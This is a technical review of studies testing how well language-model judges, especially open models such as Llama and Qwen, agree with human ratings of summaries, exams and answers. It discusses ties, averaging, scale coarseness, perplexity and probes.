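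Another approach is to combine several judges and give more weight to the reliable ones. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate reliability from the judges' verdicts alone, without any human labels. They assume that judge $k$ prefers chatbot $i$ to chatbot $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}}$$

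Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the chatbots' unknown quality scores, and $\gamma_k$ is the judge's discrimination, or its ability to tell them apart. If one chatbot's score is higher by 1, a judge with a discrimination of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, a judge with a discrimination of 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time, and a judge with a discrimination of 0 prefers it 50% of the time. The method finds the scores and discriminations that together best fit all the verdicts.

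Treating all judges as equally reliable can make a ranking worse, and more data won't fix the problem. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the confidence intervals narrowed as the number of comparisons grew, but the estimates stayed biased, so the intervals contained the true scores less often. On real benchmarks, weighting the judges improved the rankings' agreement with human preferences.

A high discrimination means that a judge's verdicts fit the ranking that the method infers from all the judges, not that they are correct. If most judges favour long answers, the ranking will favour chatbots that write them, and a judge with a strong bias towards length may get a high discrimination. Finding that discrimination grows with a judge's size would therefore not show that larger judges agree better with people. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the larger versions of Llama 2 chose the wrong answer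 more often than the smallest one did.

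## Newer open judges checked by the researchers who use them

A researcher who wants to grade patent summaries or law exams needs to know whether a judge model works on that material, and general benchmarks give only a rough idea. Researchers usually check by having people grade a sample and comparing those grades with the model's. Recent checks of open judges found correlations with human grades ranging from about zero to above 0.9. Much of that range comes from differences in how the studies calculated the correlation.

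### Summaries of public opinion

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests judges on summaries of public opinion on questions such as tariffs and tipping. The team collected 300 opinions on each of ten questions and had five language models summarise them. Other participants then wrote their own opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. For 900 of these cases, the team gave language-model judges the same material and instructions, including the participant's written opinion. The judges included the open Qwen3 family, from 0.6 billion parameters upwards.

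Larger models agreed better with people, and the 0.6B and 1.7B models did poorly on all four qualities. When judges rated a single summary, the best correlations were about 0.30 to 0.35, for representing the participant's view and for policy approval. Correlations were generally lower when judges compared two summaries, though the correlation for informativeness reached about 0.37. The paper's text gives these ranges instead of a figure for each model size.

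Proprietary models did slightly better, but not by enough to matter much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average Spearman correlation of the general-purpose models, but it was only about 0.20. When the team gave GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet three or five worked examples, the models' averages over the four qualities ranged from 0.22 to 0.27.

These low figures are partly due to the task. Each human rating came from one person, and a judge had to predict how that person would react to a summary of a political question. The study didn't measure how well another person could do this, so it's unclear how far the judges fell below human performance.

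The ratings contain some information that the judges missed. The team trained a small language model on 3,600 of the other cases, and its correlations on the 900 test cases averaged 0.45. However, the team split the cases at random, and six people had rated each summary, so the model had already seen other people's ratings of almost every summary in the test. On two new questions, its average correlation fell to about 0.16. The trained judge is therefore a poor substitute for a general one on a new question, although the team didn't report how the general judges did on those two questions.

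### Ordinary word meaning in insurance contracts

American courts often ask how ordinary people would understand a word in a law or contract, and one federal judge has consulted chatbots about this. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers match those of ordinary people. It compares models' verdicts on a text with human verdicts, as studies of text-quality grading do, though it doesn't test quality grading itself.

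Purushothama and colleagues used 138 insurance scenarios from an earlier survey. In one, a policy covers damage to "car accessories", and an accident damages the car's GPS. About 30 people per scenario had said whether the policy covered the loss. For each model, the researchers subtracted the probability of answering "not covered" from the probability of answering "covered". They measured how well this difference predicted the share of people who said "covered".

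The table shows R-squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that a straight-line prediction accounts for. It is the square of the Pearson correlation. The figures are for each model's best wording out of nine.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Llama 70B (3.1 base, 3.3 tuned) | 0.25 | 0.52 |
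| GPT-4 | – | 0.60 |

The fit improves with model size, mostly between 8B and 70B. Some of that gain may be because the tuned 70B model is a newer version. The tuned 70B model has an R-squared of 0.52 (a correlation of 0.72), and GPT-4 has one of 0.60 (a correlation of 0.77). These figures may be too high, because the scenarios have been public since 2023 and could have been in the models' training data.

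A correlation of 0.72 still leaves many wrong verdicts. With the best cut-off between "covered" and "not covered", chosen using the human answers, the 70B model matched the majority of people in 79% of scenarios, and GPT-4 did so in 83%. Always answering "covered" would have matched 61%. In practice, nobody would know the best cut-off in advance. Without any adjustment, the 70B model answered "covered" in 59 scenarios, while most people said "covered" in 84.

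The wording of the question changed the results a great deal. The 70B model did best with a plain yes/no question. With one of the other wordings, its answers were negatively correlated with people's (R-squared 0.18), so it was more likely to answer "covered" where people were less likely to. Asking whether the model agreed that the customer "is not covered", instead of "is covered", changed its rate of "covered" verdicts by 46 percentage points.

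GPT-4 was much less sensitive to wording than the 70B model, although their R-squared values were close. GPT-4 reached the same verdict with at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 scenarios, compared with only two scenarios for the 70B model. Some of the wordings contain double negatives that people also find difficult, but there is no human figure for comparison because the survey asked people only one version.

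Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5, with reasoning turned on, was relatively insensitive to wording but still agreed only weakly with people.

### Repeatable scores that people disagree with

The tuned Llama 3.1 8B is a more extreme example. It gave the same verdict with at least eight wordings in 34 scenarios, far more often than the 70B model, but its answers matched people's much less closely. With the plain yes/no question it answered "not covered" in all 138 scenarios, so a judge can be very consistent because the text has little effect on its answers.

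The two local judges that Tiwari tested, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, nearly always gave an answer the same score when they judged it again, but their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with human ratings.

Repeatability only sets an upper limit on how well a judge can agree with people. If $R_J$ is the correlation between two sets of scores from the same judge, and $R_H$ is the equivalent figure for the human ratings, then the correlation between judge and humans can be at most

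$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{R_J R_H}$$

This assumes that the random errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated. A judge with an $R_J$ of 0.25 could never have a correlation above 0.5 with human ratings, however reliable those ratings were. In Tiwari's study both quantities were probably close to 1, so the ceiling was too, but the judges still did badly. Averaging more runs would not have helped, because the judges made nearly the same errors each time.

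Repeatability also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies randomly. With that variation turned off, a model will give almost the same scores every time, whether or not they are any good. Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature, so their high repeatability may reflect that setting as much as the models.

Agreement between different judges is only slightly better evidence. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, higher than either judge's correlation with human ratings. The judges seem to have made some of the same mistakes, such as scoring weak answers too high.

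The correlations differ greatly between types of question, which the overall figures don't show. Each row below covers 60 answers, so a low correlation has a standard error of about 0.13.

| Type of question | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Following instructions | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

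Both judges were fairly good on factual questions and poor on reasoning and writing. Qwen was clearly better on mathematics, but this difference does not show up in the overall figures, where the two judges' 95% confidence intervals (0.15 to 0.41 and 0.18 to 0.49) mostly overlap. The mathematics row is therefore more useful for choosing a judge for mathematics homework, even though it is based on fewer answers.

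### Patent summaries and the effect of averaging

Llama 3 8B appears to do far better in *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization*, where it and GPT-4 both had correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 with human grades on most qualities. The texts were all patents, although the study describes them as legal documents. The human graders were master's students in computing and engineering.

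The correlations cover only five summarisation programs. People and models graded each program's summaries of the same 30 patents, and the study seems to have averaged each program's grades before comparing them. It doesn't say this outright, but the published averages reproduce its figure for GPT-4 on overall quality:

| Program | Human average | GPT-4 average | Human rank | GPT-4 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
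| GPT-3.5 | 4.45 | 3.97 | 1 | 1 |
| BART | 2.60 | 2.70 | 2 | 2 |
| XLNet | 2.47 | 2.47 | 3 | 3 |
| LongT5 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 4 | 5 |
| T5, tuned on patents | 1.70 | 2.00 | 5 | 4 |

With no ties, the Spearman correlation depends only on the differences $d$ between the two ranks of each of the $n$ programs:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{5\times 24} = 0.9$$

GPT-4 put one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Two separate mistakes of this kind would give 0.8. Five programs can be ordered in 120 ways, and eight of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.8 with the human order, so a judge that ranked the programs at random would score 0.8 or higher one time in 15. Llama 3 8B's score of 0.9 for overall quality, which ties with GPT-4's, is therefore weak evidence that it is a good judge or that it is as good as GPT-4.

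First place was also easy for judges to get right, because people rated GPT-3.5 almost two points above every other program. On accuracy, ROUGE-1's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.8 with the human ranking, the same as the ranking from GPT-4's average scores.

A simple model shows how much averaging can raise a correlation. Suppose that human and judge grades both consist of the program's true quality plus unrelated random errors of the same typical size. If the correlation over individual summaries is $r$, then the expected correlation between averages over $n$ summaries is roughly

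$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.25$ (also Llama 2 70B's average on SummEval) and 30 summaries per program, this gives 0.91. The judge in this example cannot tell a program's good summaries from its bad ones. It only gives slightly higher grades to better programs on average, and averaging over many summaries makes that tendency visible. Real errors are somewhat related, since a judge may consistently overrate one program's style, so the true gain is usually smaller.

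The opinion-summary study shows the same effect in practice. Its trained judge had a Spearman correlation of 0.44 with individual ratings of informativeness. When the team averaged the ratings for each of the five models that wrote the summaries, the correlation rose to 1.00. For neutrality, it rose from 0.49 to 0.90.

Llama 3 8B's 0.9 on patents is therefore consistent with its 0.275 on individual answers, and the 0.9 is no reason to trust the model's grade for any single patent summary.

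### Comparing one check with another

A judge's correlation with human scores also depends on how many people rated each text, because one person's rating is much noisier than the average of 30. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.3, a judge that correlates at 0.35 with one person's ratings would correlate at about 0.62 with the average of 30, without being any better a judge.

| Material | What the study correlated | People per human score | Data points | Best open judge |
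|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion summaries | Single ratings | 1 | 900 | below 0.4 |
| Short answers | Average rating per answer | 9 | 300 | 0.34 |
| Insurance scenarios | Share of people saying "covered" | about 30 | 138 | 0.72 |
| Patent summaries, overall quality | Average grade per program | not comparable | 5 | 0.9 |

Averaging over people could account for much of the difference between insurance and public opinion in this table, so we can't conclude that open judges are better on insurance. Averaging can't explain the low figure for short answers, where the nine raters agreed almost perfectly, so the judges really did perform poorly there.

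A check can show whether a particular judge, with a particular prompt, is good enough for the texts being studied. That is often all a researcher needs, if the sample is large enough. With 100 texts and a measured correlation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55. A sample of this size is enough to reject a useless judge but rarely enough to choose between two mediocre ones. The result may also no longer apply if the prompt changes or a better model starts writing the texts.

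These checks are much weaker evidence about open judges in general. They compare few models, and those models often differ in version as well as size. The researchers may also have had a reason to prefer one result. The opinion-summary team was introducing its own judge, so it had little incentive to look for the best prompt for Qwen3, and the patent researchers were proposing a way to improve summaries using a language model's feedback. But agreement rose with model size in both the Qwen3 and the Llama comparisons, which fits the results for Llama 3.1 on reference-based grading. That pattern therefore deserves more trust than any single correlation.

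### Replacing an examiner

Researchers can also check whether a model judges as well as one of the people it would replace. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) did this for German law exams, where human grading is known to vary. In an earlier German study it cites, 23 graders marked the same 15 exams, and the highest and lowest marks for an exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

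Nagl and colleagues collected 45 solutions to 15 exam cases. For each case, one solution came from a person working alone, one from a person using AI, and one from a language model. Three reviewers from a group of five graded each solution without knowing who had written it. Six language-model judges then graded the same solutions with the same marking scheme and a model answer.

They used a test that Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025. It compares the judge with each reviewer in turn, checking whether the judge's grades are at least as close to the other reviewers' grades as that reviewer's are. The judge gets a small allowance because it costs less than a person, and its advantage must be statistically significant. A judge passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons. The table shows the results for the 30 solutions that people wrote, alone or with AI.

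| Judge | Type | Share of the five reviewers it beat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Proprietary | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Proprietary | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proprietary | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 20% or less |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Open | 20% or less |

Both open judges failed, as did two of the four proprietary ones. Size doesn't explain the order, since Qwen3.5 failed with 397 billion parameters and one of the two judges that passed is a "mini" model. However, the differences are small. Sonnet and Gemini each missed the pass mark by one reviewer, and the open judges missed it by at least two. Each reviewer had graded between 7 and 21 of the solutions used in the test, well below the 50 to 100 that Calderon and colleagues recommend. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's 60% runs from 15% to 95%. The result is a reason to be careful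 with open judges for this task, but it doesn't establish that they are worse than proprietary ones.

Nagl and colleagues report that all six judges did worse on the solutions written by language models. GPT-5.4-mini went from beating three of the five reviewers to beating none. This is a problem for anyone who validates a judge on human writing and then uses it to grade chatbot output.

The open judges did much better at ranking. Nagl and colleagues had every judge grade the exam solutions of 12 language models. The other five judges' rankings each had a Spearman correlation between 0.92 and 0.97 with GPT-5.4-mini's, which measures agreement with another judge, not with people. A researcher who already accepts GPT-5.4-mini's ranking of the 12 models would get a similar one from DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen3.5, though neither could replace an examiner marking a single student's paper.

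## Why a simple metric can beat an open judge

Plain BARTScore runs on a model with well under a billion parameters, yet its scores matched SummEval's expert ratings of coherence and relevance better than Llama 2 70B's did. Llama 2 may be unable to distinguish good summaries from bad ones. However, even a judge with that ability will get a low correlation if it gives nearly every text the same grade, grades the wrong quality, or often replies without a grade. The comparison may also have favoured the metric. Researchers have tested most of these explanations, though rarely on Llama 2 itself.

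### How ties lower a correlation

Suppose people rank ten texts from worst to best with no ties. A judge gives the worst two a 3 and the other eight a 4. It puts no pair in the wrong order, but its Spearman correlation with people is only 0.70 because its grades don't distinguish between texts within each group. Suppose a metric with continuous scores instead swaps the first text with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. It puts five pairs in the wrong order but has a correlation of 0.94.

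More generally, suppose a judge never reverses a pair and gives grade $k$ to a share $p_k$ of a large set of texts. Its Spearman correlation with an untied human ranking is then

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1-\sum_k p_k^3}$$

Giving most texts the same grade lowers a judge's correlation with human ratings. A short scale alone does little harm, because a judge that uses five grades equally often can still reach 0.98.

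Kendall's tau has several versions, which differ mainly in how they treat ties. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compares the versions that researchers have used to test translation metrics. In the example above, the judge orders 16 of the 45 pairs correctly and ties the other 29, while the metric orders 40 correctly and reverses 5. In the table, $C$ is the number of correctly ordered pairs, $D$ the number reversed, $T$ the number tied by the judge and $N$ the total. The formulas are simplified by assuming that the human ratings have no ties.

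| Measure | Formula | Coarse judge | Metric with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | $(C-D)/N$ | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Tau-b | $(C-D)/\sqrt{N(N-T)}$ | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Version from a 2010 translation workshop | $(C-D-T)/N$ | −0.29 | 0.78 |
| Version from the 2013 workshop | $(C-D)/(C+D)$ | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Share of pairs correct | $C/N$ | 0.36 | 0.89 |

The same ten grades can score anywhere from −0.29 to 1.00. Shen and colleagues used tau-b, which is fairly forgiving of a judge's ties.

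Ties in the human grades have the opposite effect. If people gave eight of the ten texts the same grade, a metric that gave each text a different score could reach at most 0.70, while a judge that tied the same eight could reach 1. This may partly explain why Llama 2 70B beat plain BARTScore on consistency, where the experts' grades bunch near the top. A judge's ties can also be correct. In the translation data that Deutsch and colleagues examined, people tied 42% to 53% of pairs and GPT judges tied 47% to 70%, while two metrics trained to predict human scores tied at most 1.3%.

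Ties can even make a judge look better. If a judge gives every summary of an article the same grade, the correlation for that article is undefined, and researchers usually leave it out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded a trained metric's scores into a few wide bands, which excluded many of the harder source texts and raised the average correlation by a large margin. A per-source correlation should therefore be reported with the number of sources included in the average.

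### How open judges spread their grades

The best measurements of ties in newer open judges come from Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*. They had three open models grade 15,406 chatbot answers to 4,000 requests, changing only the grading scale. They compared the grades with GPT-4's scores rather than people's. In the table, the Spearman correlations cover all the answers, while the Kendall correlations compare answers to the same request.

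| Judge | Scale | Pairs tied | Spearman | Tau-a | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Accept or reject | 50% | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1 to 5 | 24% | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 to 100 | 14% | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Accept or reject | 51% | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1 to 5 | 30% | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0 to 100 | 10% | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
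| Nemotron 30B | Accept or reject | 58% | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Nemotron 30B | 1 to 5 | 26% | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Nemotron 30B | 0 to 100 | 12% | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The 0-to-100 scale is much coarser than it looks. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and most of their scores were multiples of five. Gondara and colleagues calculate that scores on this scale tied as often as they would with 7 to 10 equally used grades, compared with 3 to 4 for the 1-to-5 scale.

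The accept-or-reject scale is the best of the three for DeepSeek and Nemotron by tau-b, but the worst for every judge by tau-a. Tau-a is the better guide for picking the best answer, because ties have to be broken at random. With accept or reject, the top score was tied for 77% to 78% of requests.

Coarse grades lower these judges' Spearman correlations fairly little. Moving from the 1-to-5 scale to the 0-to-100 scale raised the correlation by 0.03 to 0.04 for DeepSeek and Qwen, and by about 0.1 for Nemotron. At the tie rates seen on the 1-to-5 scale, the maximum possible correlation is between 0.91 and 0.97. If ties shrink an imperfect correlation in the same proportion, even the 0.91 limit would only reduce a correlation of 0.38 to 0.35.

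On SummEval, plain BARTScore reached 0.38 on both coherence and relevance, while Llama 2 70B reached 0.23 and 0.25. For ties alone to cause a drop that large, a judge using two grades would have to give one of them to about 85% of the summaries. Shen and colleagues don't report how often Llama 2 gave each grade, but they released the models' replies, so anyone could count the grades.

The ratio of tau-b to Spearman correlation indirectly shows how widely a judge spreads its grades, because ties raise tau-b relative to Spearman. On coherence and relevance, the ratio is about 0.72 for BARTScore, which has almost no ties, and about 0.80 for both Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT. It would be nearer 0.88 for a judge that used only two grades. Llama 2 70B therefore probably spread its grades about as widely as ChatGPT did, and ties explain little of its shortfall.

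Ties can be a much bigger problem on other tasks. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Both sizes of gpt-oss used much of the scale. Two Qwen3 models gave mostly grades near 10, and the larger, with 235 billion parameters, did so even more than the one with 30 billion.

### What ties conceal

A judge that gives two texts the same grade may slightly prefer one, with the grade too coarse to show it, or may be unable to tell which is better. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tests this on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with the better one labelled. Llama 3.1 8B, grading from 1 to 9, gave both answers the same grade in 35% of pairs. In those pairs, the better answer had the higher expected score (the average of the possible grades, weighted by the model's probability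 for each) 69% of the time, so the model could distinguish them to some extent.

If each tie counts as half right, the model's accuracy was 72.2% with written grades and 79.3% with expected scores. Nearly all of the gain comes from the tied pairs. Coarse grades therefore account for about a quarter of the model's shortfall from perfect accuracy, and the rest comes from pairs where even the expected score is higher for the wrong answer.

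Asking the model to reason before grading concentrated its probabilities on fewer grades and lowered its accuracy with expected scores to 72.7%. Shen and colleagues' Llama 2 prompt also asked for a reason first, so it may have discarded some information in the same way.

More capable judges can detect more differences that their tied scores don't show. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers twice, once by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two directly. GPT-5 gave tied scores to 59.8% of the pairs, but called 3.9% ties when comparing them directly. When the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, GPT-5 picked that answer in the direct comparison 78.5% of the time. The labels were scores stored with the dataset, not new human ratings.

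Direct comparison was not always better than scoring. When Landesberg had judges choose the best of four answers under a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse. In another of the paper's tests, five judges scored answers to 500 requests one at a time. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest correlation among answers to the same request, at 0.23, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.2. The test of tied pairs used only GPT-5, so it isn't clear how much better Llama would have done with direct comparisons.

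### Grading the wrong quality

A judge may notice a real fault in a text but lower the score for the wrong quality. Shen and colleagues found that ChatGPT marked some summaries down for fluency because they left out important details, and others for consistency because they repeated a phrase. When ChatGPT graded consistency, 42% of its evaluations for the weakest program included reasoning about another quality, compared with 10% for T5, one of the best programs. They did not make a full count, and they give no figures for Llama 2.

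The multiple-choice prompt partly tests how much irrelevant reasons matter, because it leaves ChatGPT no room to invent them. With this prompt, ChatGPT's grades rose, but its average correlation with the experts did not improve. Irrelevant reasons therefore don't seem to be the main thing limiting its agreement with people.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran a more direct test. They took 1,000 good texts, mostly a few hundred words or less, and altered each text in 18 ways, with each alteration meant to damage one quality. People who read detailed definitions agreed with the intended effects 94.4% of the time. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell after four of the alterations.

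| Alteration | Fluency | Coherence | Grammar | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

GPT-3.5 failed in two different ways. It clearly detected the conflicting facts but lowered every score, including grammar, so it didn't keep the qualities separate. When the sentences were out of order, its scores barely changed, even for coherence, which suggests it either didn't detect the fault or gave it little weight.

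GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing damage but worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged, so stronger models can also confuse one quality with another. The only open model in the test was Prometheus, the judge that Kim and colleagues trained from Llama 2-Chat 13B. It did worst on both measures and hardly distinguished between the qualities. Hu and colleagues suggest that its small size and its GPT-4-written training data may explain this. They didn't test Llama 2-Chat without that training, so the result provides little evidence about Llama 2 as a zero-shot judge.

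Confusion between qualities is a poor explanation for a judge losing to a simple metric. ROUGE and BERTScore give each summary a single score, whichever quality the researcher is measuring, and BARTScore seems to have been used the same way on SummEval. A judge that gave each summary one overall grade would separate the qualities no worse than these metrics do, so it would lose to them only if that grade were worse.

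Newer judges may not confuse qualities more than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 essay judges, including the open Qwen3 32B, for halo, the tendency for scores on different qualities to move together more than they should. On one set of essays, the judges' halo ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, while the two human raters scored 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the judges' median was 0.37, and the human raters scored 0.53 and 0.59. Qwen3 32B had one of the higher halo scores among the judges on the second set, but it still fell between the two human raters.

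### Instructions and perplexity

The main advantage of a language-model judge should be that a researcher can tell it what to look for. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such instructions help, using eight datasets with 34 human-graded criteria. The study gave each judge three prompts. One asked only for the quality of the response, another named the criterion, and the third added a definition of the criterion and a description of each grade.

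They also scored texts by perplexity, without prompting the judge for a grade. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is under a model, here given the task. It equals $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the score from BARTScore's formula with the judge in place of BART, so ranking texts by low perplexity is the same as ranking them by BARTScore with a larger model. Perplexity is a useful control because the model's weights stay the same and only the scoring method changes. The table shows average Pearson correlations with human grades.

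| Judge | Perplexity | General quality | Criterion named | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion improved most models' agreement with human ratings, but describing it in full added almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo and only 0.02 for Llama 3 70B. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions have little effect. That conclusion fits the small models less well, since the full description added 0.06 for Llama 3 8B and 0.05 for Mistral 7B. Even with the full description, Mistral's grades agreed with human ratings slightly less than its own perplexity did.

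On SummEval, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.41, while the best of the three prompts had 0.38. On fluency, perplexity scored 0.43 and no prompt exceeded 0.31. A model can therefore contain useful information about writing quality that its written grade doesn't reflect. This probably explains much of why BARTScore does well on summaries, since it uses what a model has learned about likely text and doesn't need the model to follow an instruction.

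The paper's claim that perplexity suits writing quality in general has weaker support. Perplexity's average correlation with human ratings on such criteria is 0.51, against 0.44 for prompting. But one of these criteria, harmlessness, has a correlation of exactly 1.000, which is believable only if very few answers were graded. Across the other six such criteria the paper lists, perplexity averages 0.47 and the prompts average 0.42 to 0.45.

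Perplexity is a poor substitute for a judge when the task involves checking content, such as whether a chatbot's reply uses a given fact. On that criterion, perplexity from Llama 3 70B had a correlation of only 0.08 with human ratings, while naming the criterion in a prompt gave 0.29. For the 8B model, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.23.

Weaker judges seem to lack the ability to grade logical correctness. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.68 and Llama 3 70B only 0.34, and all the models except GPT-4 mostly gave high grades to wrong solutions. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that a judge must be able to solve a problem to grade a solution to it. Chandak and colleagues' results support this, since small judges did much better when given the correct answer.

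Hu and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same whether they gave it only a term, such as "fluency", or a long definition, whereas people's answers changed. Telling the models to consider only the stated quality helped only slightly and inconsistently. Other kinds of instruction may work better. In *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025) looked for measurable features of summaries that track human scores. Telling GPT judges to use those features improved their agreement with people, but they tested only GPT models.

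### Unusable replies and long inputs

Replacing a judge's unusable replies with random grades can lower its correlation with human ratings, as it did for GPT-4o on SummEval. But this would explain the whole gap between Llama 2 70B and BARTScore on coherence and relevance only if more than a third of Llama's replies were unusable. Some early open models, such as Vicuna 13B, could fail that often. However, Llama 2-Chat 7B almost always gave a usable answer in Plátek and colleagues' test, and a model ten times the size seems unlikely to do far worse on a similar request.

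Unreadable verdicts have become rare with current open models, at least with short prompts. Gondara and colleagues could read at least 99.8% of verdicts from every judge in every format, even with a limit of 16 tokens per verdict. Nemotron still agreed with the reference less than the other two judges did, so format does not explain its lower agreement.

Computing scores from the judge model's output probabilities, rather than its written answers, gives every text a score and so separates format failures from poor judgement. When Zhang and colleagues scored chatbot replies this way, Llama 2-Chat 7B still fell far behind ChatGPT, so format failures can't account for that gap.

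There is less evidence on long inputs. News stories of the kind in SummEval fit easily within Llama 2's context limit, so missing text can't explain its results there. Podcast transcripts often don't fit, yet Llama 2-Chat 13B, using pairwise comparison, still beat BERTScore on podcast summaries. None of these experiments varied input length alone, so they don't isolate its effect.

### An uneven contest

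Training on SummEval's news collection gave the tuned versions of BARTScore an advantage. BARTScore-CNN leads Llama 2 70B by 0.15 on average, and this training accounts for about two-thirds of that lead. Plain BARTScore, which had no such training, leads Llama 2 70B by the remaining amount.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, plain and tuned BARTScore both beat ChatGPT on NewsRoom's summaries but failed on short stories. BARTScore can therefore do well on news summaries without having been trained on the collection it is tested on, but its wins there are poor evidence that it can judge text in general.

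Access to a reference answer can be a larger advantage than tuning, but it can't explain BARTScore's lead on SummEval, because BARTScore used the article rather than a reference, as Llama 2 did. ROUGE and BERTScore had references, though poor ones, and ROUGE-1 still did worse than the 70B model. References probably mattered more on WebNLG, where METEOR beat Llama 2-Chat 13B at judging meaning.

Giving the judge the reference too would test this explanation. Even very small Qwen3 models graded mathematics answers well when they had a reference, so a small model that fails without one may just not know the answer. But Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B still did worse than substring matching at grading trivia answers when given the same list of accepted answers, largely because they were too lenient. Llama 2 also did poorly at grading answers to open-ended questions, even with a reference.

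### Information inside the model

Researchers can also look for judgements that a judge never expresses by training a probe, a small extra model, on the judge's activations. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that probes on Qwen3 14B and Prometheus recovered useful information that the models' output probabilities missed. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that written scores from models with up to 10 billion parameters were much worse than a large model's, and used probes to look for the missing signal in the small models' activations.

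*LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) connects this to coarse grades by comparing probes with written labels for how relevant a document is to a search query. The probes agreed better with the reference where a model's written labels clustered at the high end of the scale. Those models apparently encoded differences in relevance that their labels did not show.

Probes overstate what a zero-shot judge could do because they learn from labelled examples. A probe might find features that correlate with quality, such as length or topic, even if the model doesn't use them when grading. Expected scores and perplexity are cleaner tests in this respect because neither needs labels.

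The smallest Llama 2 model seems to lack ability on some tasks, since it did no better than chance on WebNLG's meaning comparisons even when its judgements were taken from probabilities and corrected for position bias. The 13B model's agreement with SummEval's experts, however, rose sharply when Liusie and colleagues changed how they obtained its judgements. They didn't test the 70B model. Computing its expected scores and perplexity on the summaries that Shen and colleagues used would be the most direct way to find out why it lost to BARTScore.
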